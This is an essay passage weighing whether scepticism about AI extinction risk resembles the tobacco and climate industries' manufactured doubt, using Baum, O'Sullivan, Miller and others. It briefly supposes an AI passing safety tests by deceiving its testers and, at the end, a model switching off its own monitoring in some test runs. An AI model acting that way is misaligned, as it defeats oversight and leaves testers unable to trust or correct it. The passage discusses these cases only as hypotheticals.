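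Baum thought two groups had a reason to politicise doubt about superintelligence. Companies might want to avoid regulation, and academics might want to protect their field's reputation and funding, which had suffered before when researchers promised too much. He found only small hints that either group was doing this, but he saw potential for much more, especially if government regulation became a serious prospect. He thought much of the scepticism was honest, and he did not claim that politicisation was bound to grow, that anyone was paying the sceptics or that the sceptics were wrong.

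His second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), distinguishes misinformation, which is false, from disinformation, which someone spreads to deceive. One of its examples is a statement by the psychologist Steven Pinker that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence. A survey had counted 45, including one at Pinker's university. Pinker may well not have known of any, so this looks like a mistake rather than a deception.

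Baum also noted that most claims about superintelligence are unresolved. For example, Nick Bostrom worries that an AI might pass its safety tests by deceiving the testers, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks testers would notice the danger before the AI became clever enough to deceive them. Baum preferred to stop misinformation before it spreads, because people go on using false information even after they accept a correction. That is sensible for claims already known to be false, but doing the same with unresolved claims could suppress some that turn out to be true.

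Regulation has since become a serious prospect, and people in the industry have spent heavily to limit it. In August 2025, as American states were considering laws on AI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. The timing and the money fit Baum's concern, but the method doesn't, because the fund has argued mainly that differing state laws would eliminate jobs and weaken the United States against China. A person can believe that and still think AI might be very dangerous. No document like the 1969 memo has become public so far.

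AI companies have also spent money on the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The tobacco equivalent would have been the heads of three cigarette companies signing a cancer warning in 1954.

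### The denial label

Severin Field compares scepticism about AI safety to the scepticism that delayed climate policy, but his comparison is about consequences, not motives. Doubt can do harm in both cases if it is mistaken, but this can't be a reason to think the sceptics are wrong, because the harm arises only if they are. If Field is right that many sceptics haven't come across the research on AI safety, the comparison with tobacco is also a poor guide to what to do, because it suggests exposing them as if they were paid to dispute the argument, when they need to hear it.

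Yampolskiy goes further in his survey of AI risk scepticism. He draws parallels with other kinds of science scepticism, looks for the causes of the doubt, and ends by suggesting ways to reduce it among AI researchers. This would be a reasonable way to study people who reject a settled finding, but when the question is still open, it assumes that the sceptics are wrong. One could just as easily study the causes of *belief* in AI risk and ways to reduce it, and that wouldn't show whether the risk is real either.

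Critics of AI have objected to the label in a related dispute. In an article, the AI executive Louis Rosenberg accused unnamed pundits of "AI denialism" for claiming that progress had stalled or that the boom was a bubble, and attributed their opinions to a fear that humans would no longer be the cleverest species. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens replied that denialism means rejecting established facts, and that Rosenberg had quietly replaced this meaning with the psychological sense of denial, a reaction to unwelcome news. He wrote that calling critics denialists is "poisoning the well", because it turns readers against them before they have heard the argument.

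In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the linguist Bender (2026) objected to the same article for a different reason. She co-wrote *The AI Con*, a book critical of the industry, and argued that the label presents people like her as frightened or badly informed when they have considered the industry's premises and rejected them.

Stevens is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and many biologists would call intelligent design a form of science denial. His point about definitions is still correct, and anyone who dismissed his objection because of his affiliation would be making the mistake he describes.

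The label "denial" is easier to defend for these objections because they concern AI's abilities rather than the risk of extinction. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies it to press coverage that portrays chatbots as incapable of basic tasks. A reader can check such a claim by giving a chatbot the task. If the chatbot repeatedly succeeds and the critic still says it can't, "denial" is a fair description. Nobody can check a claim about extinction this way, and there is no consensus on it to deny.

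### Warnings that serve the people who give them

Others turn the comparison around and accuse those who warn about AI of acting out of self-interest. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He argues that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In his view, talk of a godlike machine justifies enormous valuations for companies without steady profits, makes their leaders look indispensable, and draws attention away from present harms, such as software that dictates every movement of a warehouse worker.

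As evidence, O'Sullivan cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and he was soon back in charge. O'Sullivan concludes that the company gave up its stated mission as soon as it conflicted with profit. The episode suggests that OpenAI's investors and staff had more power than its board. But it is weak evidence that they thought the danger was invented, because an employee who feared superintelligence might also have trusted Altman and wanted him to be the one to build it.

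The history in O'Sullivan's own essay also counts against the charge. He traces the idea to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, then to Yudkowsky and to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and none of these people had an AI product to sell. He answers that the idea spread because a wealthy movement, effective altruism, gave it money and access to governments. That may well explain why so many people have heard of the risk, but funding can help true ideas spread too.

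*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a second version of the charge: big AI companies call AI dangerous so that governments will restrict the free models that compete with theirs. O'Sullivan thinks the companies want minimal regulation, in which case they would warn about AI but resist binding laws. If the second version is right, they would welcome laws that burden their rivals.

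A California law of September 2025 offers a small test. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic supported it. Neither version predicts that a large company would support a rule aimed mostly at companies like itself. But the test isn't decisive, because the law largely required what Anthropic already did, and supporting it may have been good publicity.

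### The same questions for both sides

A speaker's interest in a claim makes their statement weaker evidence for it, and a likelihood ratio shows by how much. Suppose a company that profits from alarm would warn of extinction with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, so the warning is almost no evidence of danger. Suppose instead that a senior researcher would leave a well-paid job to give the same warning with probability 0.10 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. The ratio is then 0.10/0.02, or 5, so the warning is stronger evidence. Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are closer to the second case, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

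The company's ratio can fall to 1 but will not normally fall below it. If a firm raises the alarm for profit, its warning gives us no reason to think that AI is *safe*, just as playing down the danger for profit would give us no reason to think that AI is dangerous. So even if O'Sullivan is entirely right about Altman and Musk, we should do no more than ignore what they say and look at the remaining evidence.

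The questions that exposed the cigarette companies can be put to AI companies on both sides.

| Question | Cigarette companies | AI companies that play down the danger | AI companies that stress the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they gain if people believe them? | Yes, through sales | Yes, through lighter rules | Possibly, through investment or rules that hinder rivals |
| Did they hide who was paying? | Often | Their leaders speak openly, but some lobbying goes through other groups | The same |
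| Do their private records contradict them? | Yes | Nobody has shown this | Nobody has shown this |
| Do they dispute a settled finding? | Yes | No, because experts are divided | No, for the same reason |
| Do many independent experts agree with them? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last question is the most useful to an outsider who can't see private records. Once hardly any scientist defended the tobacco industry's claims without being paid by it, money was the best explanation for why scientists defended them. Leaving out every AI company, whether reassuring or alarming, still leaves academics who think the risk is overstated and academics who put it at 10% or more. Company money therefore can't explain most of the disagreement, although grants from companies and effective altruist funders may have influenced some of the academics.

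### Can anyone define illegitimate dissent?

Philosophers have looked for a test of illegitimate dissent that does not depend on knowing the dissenters' motives. Much of this debate starts from Biddle and Leuschner's *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015). They propose that dissent is harmful if four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it protects producers at the public's expense, and the producers and the people at risk are mostly different. The tobacco campaign meets all four conditions.

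Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that these conditions miss obvious cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who say childhood vaccines are unsafe, work against the financial interests of drug companies. In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller accepts this and offers three conditions of his own, under which dissent is inappropriate if it fails any one of them.

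- The process that produced the dissent, and made it a basis for public action, must be politically legitimate. Massive lobbying would break this condition.
- The harm that would follow if the dissenters were wrong must fall fairly on different groups.
- The dissenters must use standards of evidence that could reveal either answer. Miller's example of a breach is an industry researcher who tested modified corn on ladybirds. In the first experiment nearly all of them had died after eight days, so in the next one he stopped recording after seven and declared the corn safe.

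The second condition is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about what is harmful. Doctors say withholding AIDS drugs kills patients, while HIV deniers say the drugs cause the illness. Miller judges the harm by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, which he decides using his earlier conditions for a trustworthy consensus.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt*, think no set of criteria will work, because each also excludes useful disagreement. According to Furman's review of the book, they point out that a rule against financial interests would disqualify some defenders of mainstream science. Paul Offit, a leading supporter of vaccines, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy. In an earlier article, *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage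 dissenters?* (2014), they also rejected the proposal that dissenters deserve a hearing only if they respond to criticism and share some standards with their opponents.

They would prefer to work on public trust in science, since false dissent does little damage where people trust scientists. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki listened to HIV deniers partly because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism, and about 330,000 people died as a result. Furman thinks they underestimate how hard it is to win such trust. They want scientists to be open about the value judgements in their work, but a layperson often needs technical training even to see where those judgements are.

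Miller partly agrees with them about remedies and concedes that attacking illegitimate dissent may be unwise even when someone can identify it. *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) offers a narrower test, under which dissent does damage when skewed research is combined with effective publicity, whatever the dissenters' motives.

### A climate case and an AI case

The Global Climate Coalition was a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies. In the early 1990s it told politicians and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was not well understood. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote in an internal report that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied" and that the theories of climate contrarians were unconvincing. The coalition left the passage about the contrarians out of the version it circulated.

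On Miller's account, the coalition is easy to condemn. It lobbied on a massive scale, and if it was wrong, people in poor and low-lying countries would suffer while its members kept their profits. De Melo-Martín and Intemann could reply that wind turbine makers lobby too, and that if climate scientists were wrong, coal miners would lose their jobs while the turbine makers profited. To choose between the two sides, Miller has to ask whose view rests on knowledge, and the consensus among climate scientists settles that. The internal report would have settled it more directly, but it came out only years later, in a lawsuit, too late to be much help to politicians deciding whom to believe.

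In AI, Yann LeCun dismissed the danger of superintelligence while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In 2024 he and Meta both opposed a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. He spoke under his own name, and his employer was public knowledge. He also gave reasons that evidence could undermine, such as his claim that language models can't plan or understand the physical world. He therefore does well on Miller's third condition. Some of his opponents do worse. If an AI's bad behaviour in tests counts as proof of danger, and its good behaviour counts as proof that it is deceiving the testers, no test could show that it is safe.

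The fairness condition is harder to apply. If LeCun is wrong, everyone could die, while Meta would have profited in the meantime. If those who warn of AI risk are wrong, patients may wait longer for cures that AI could have found. Miller would break the tie by consulting the expert consensus, but there is none on AI risk, so his account can't be used to judge LeCun. That leaves only de Melo-Martín and Intemann's advice to answer the argument.

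A charge of manufactured doubt could still be fair if it concerned something narrower than extinction. Suppose a company's private tests found that its model switched off its own monitoring in 5% of runs, and the company told regulators it had never seen this happen. That would be the same offence as the cigarette companies', and the test records would be enough to prove it without a consensus about extinction.
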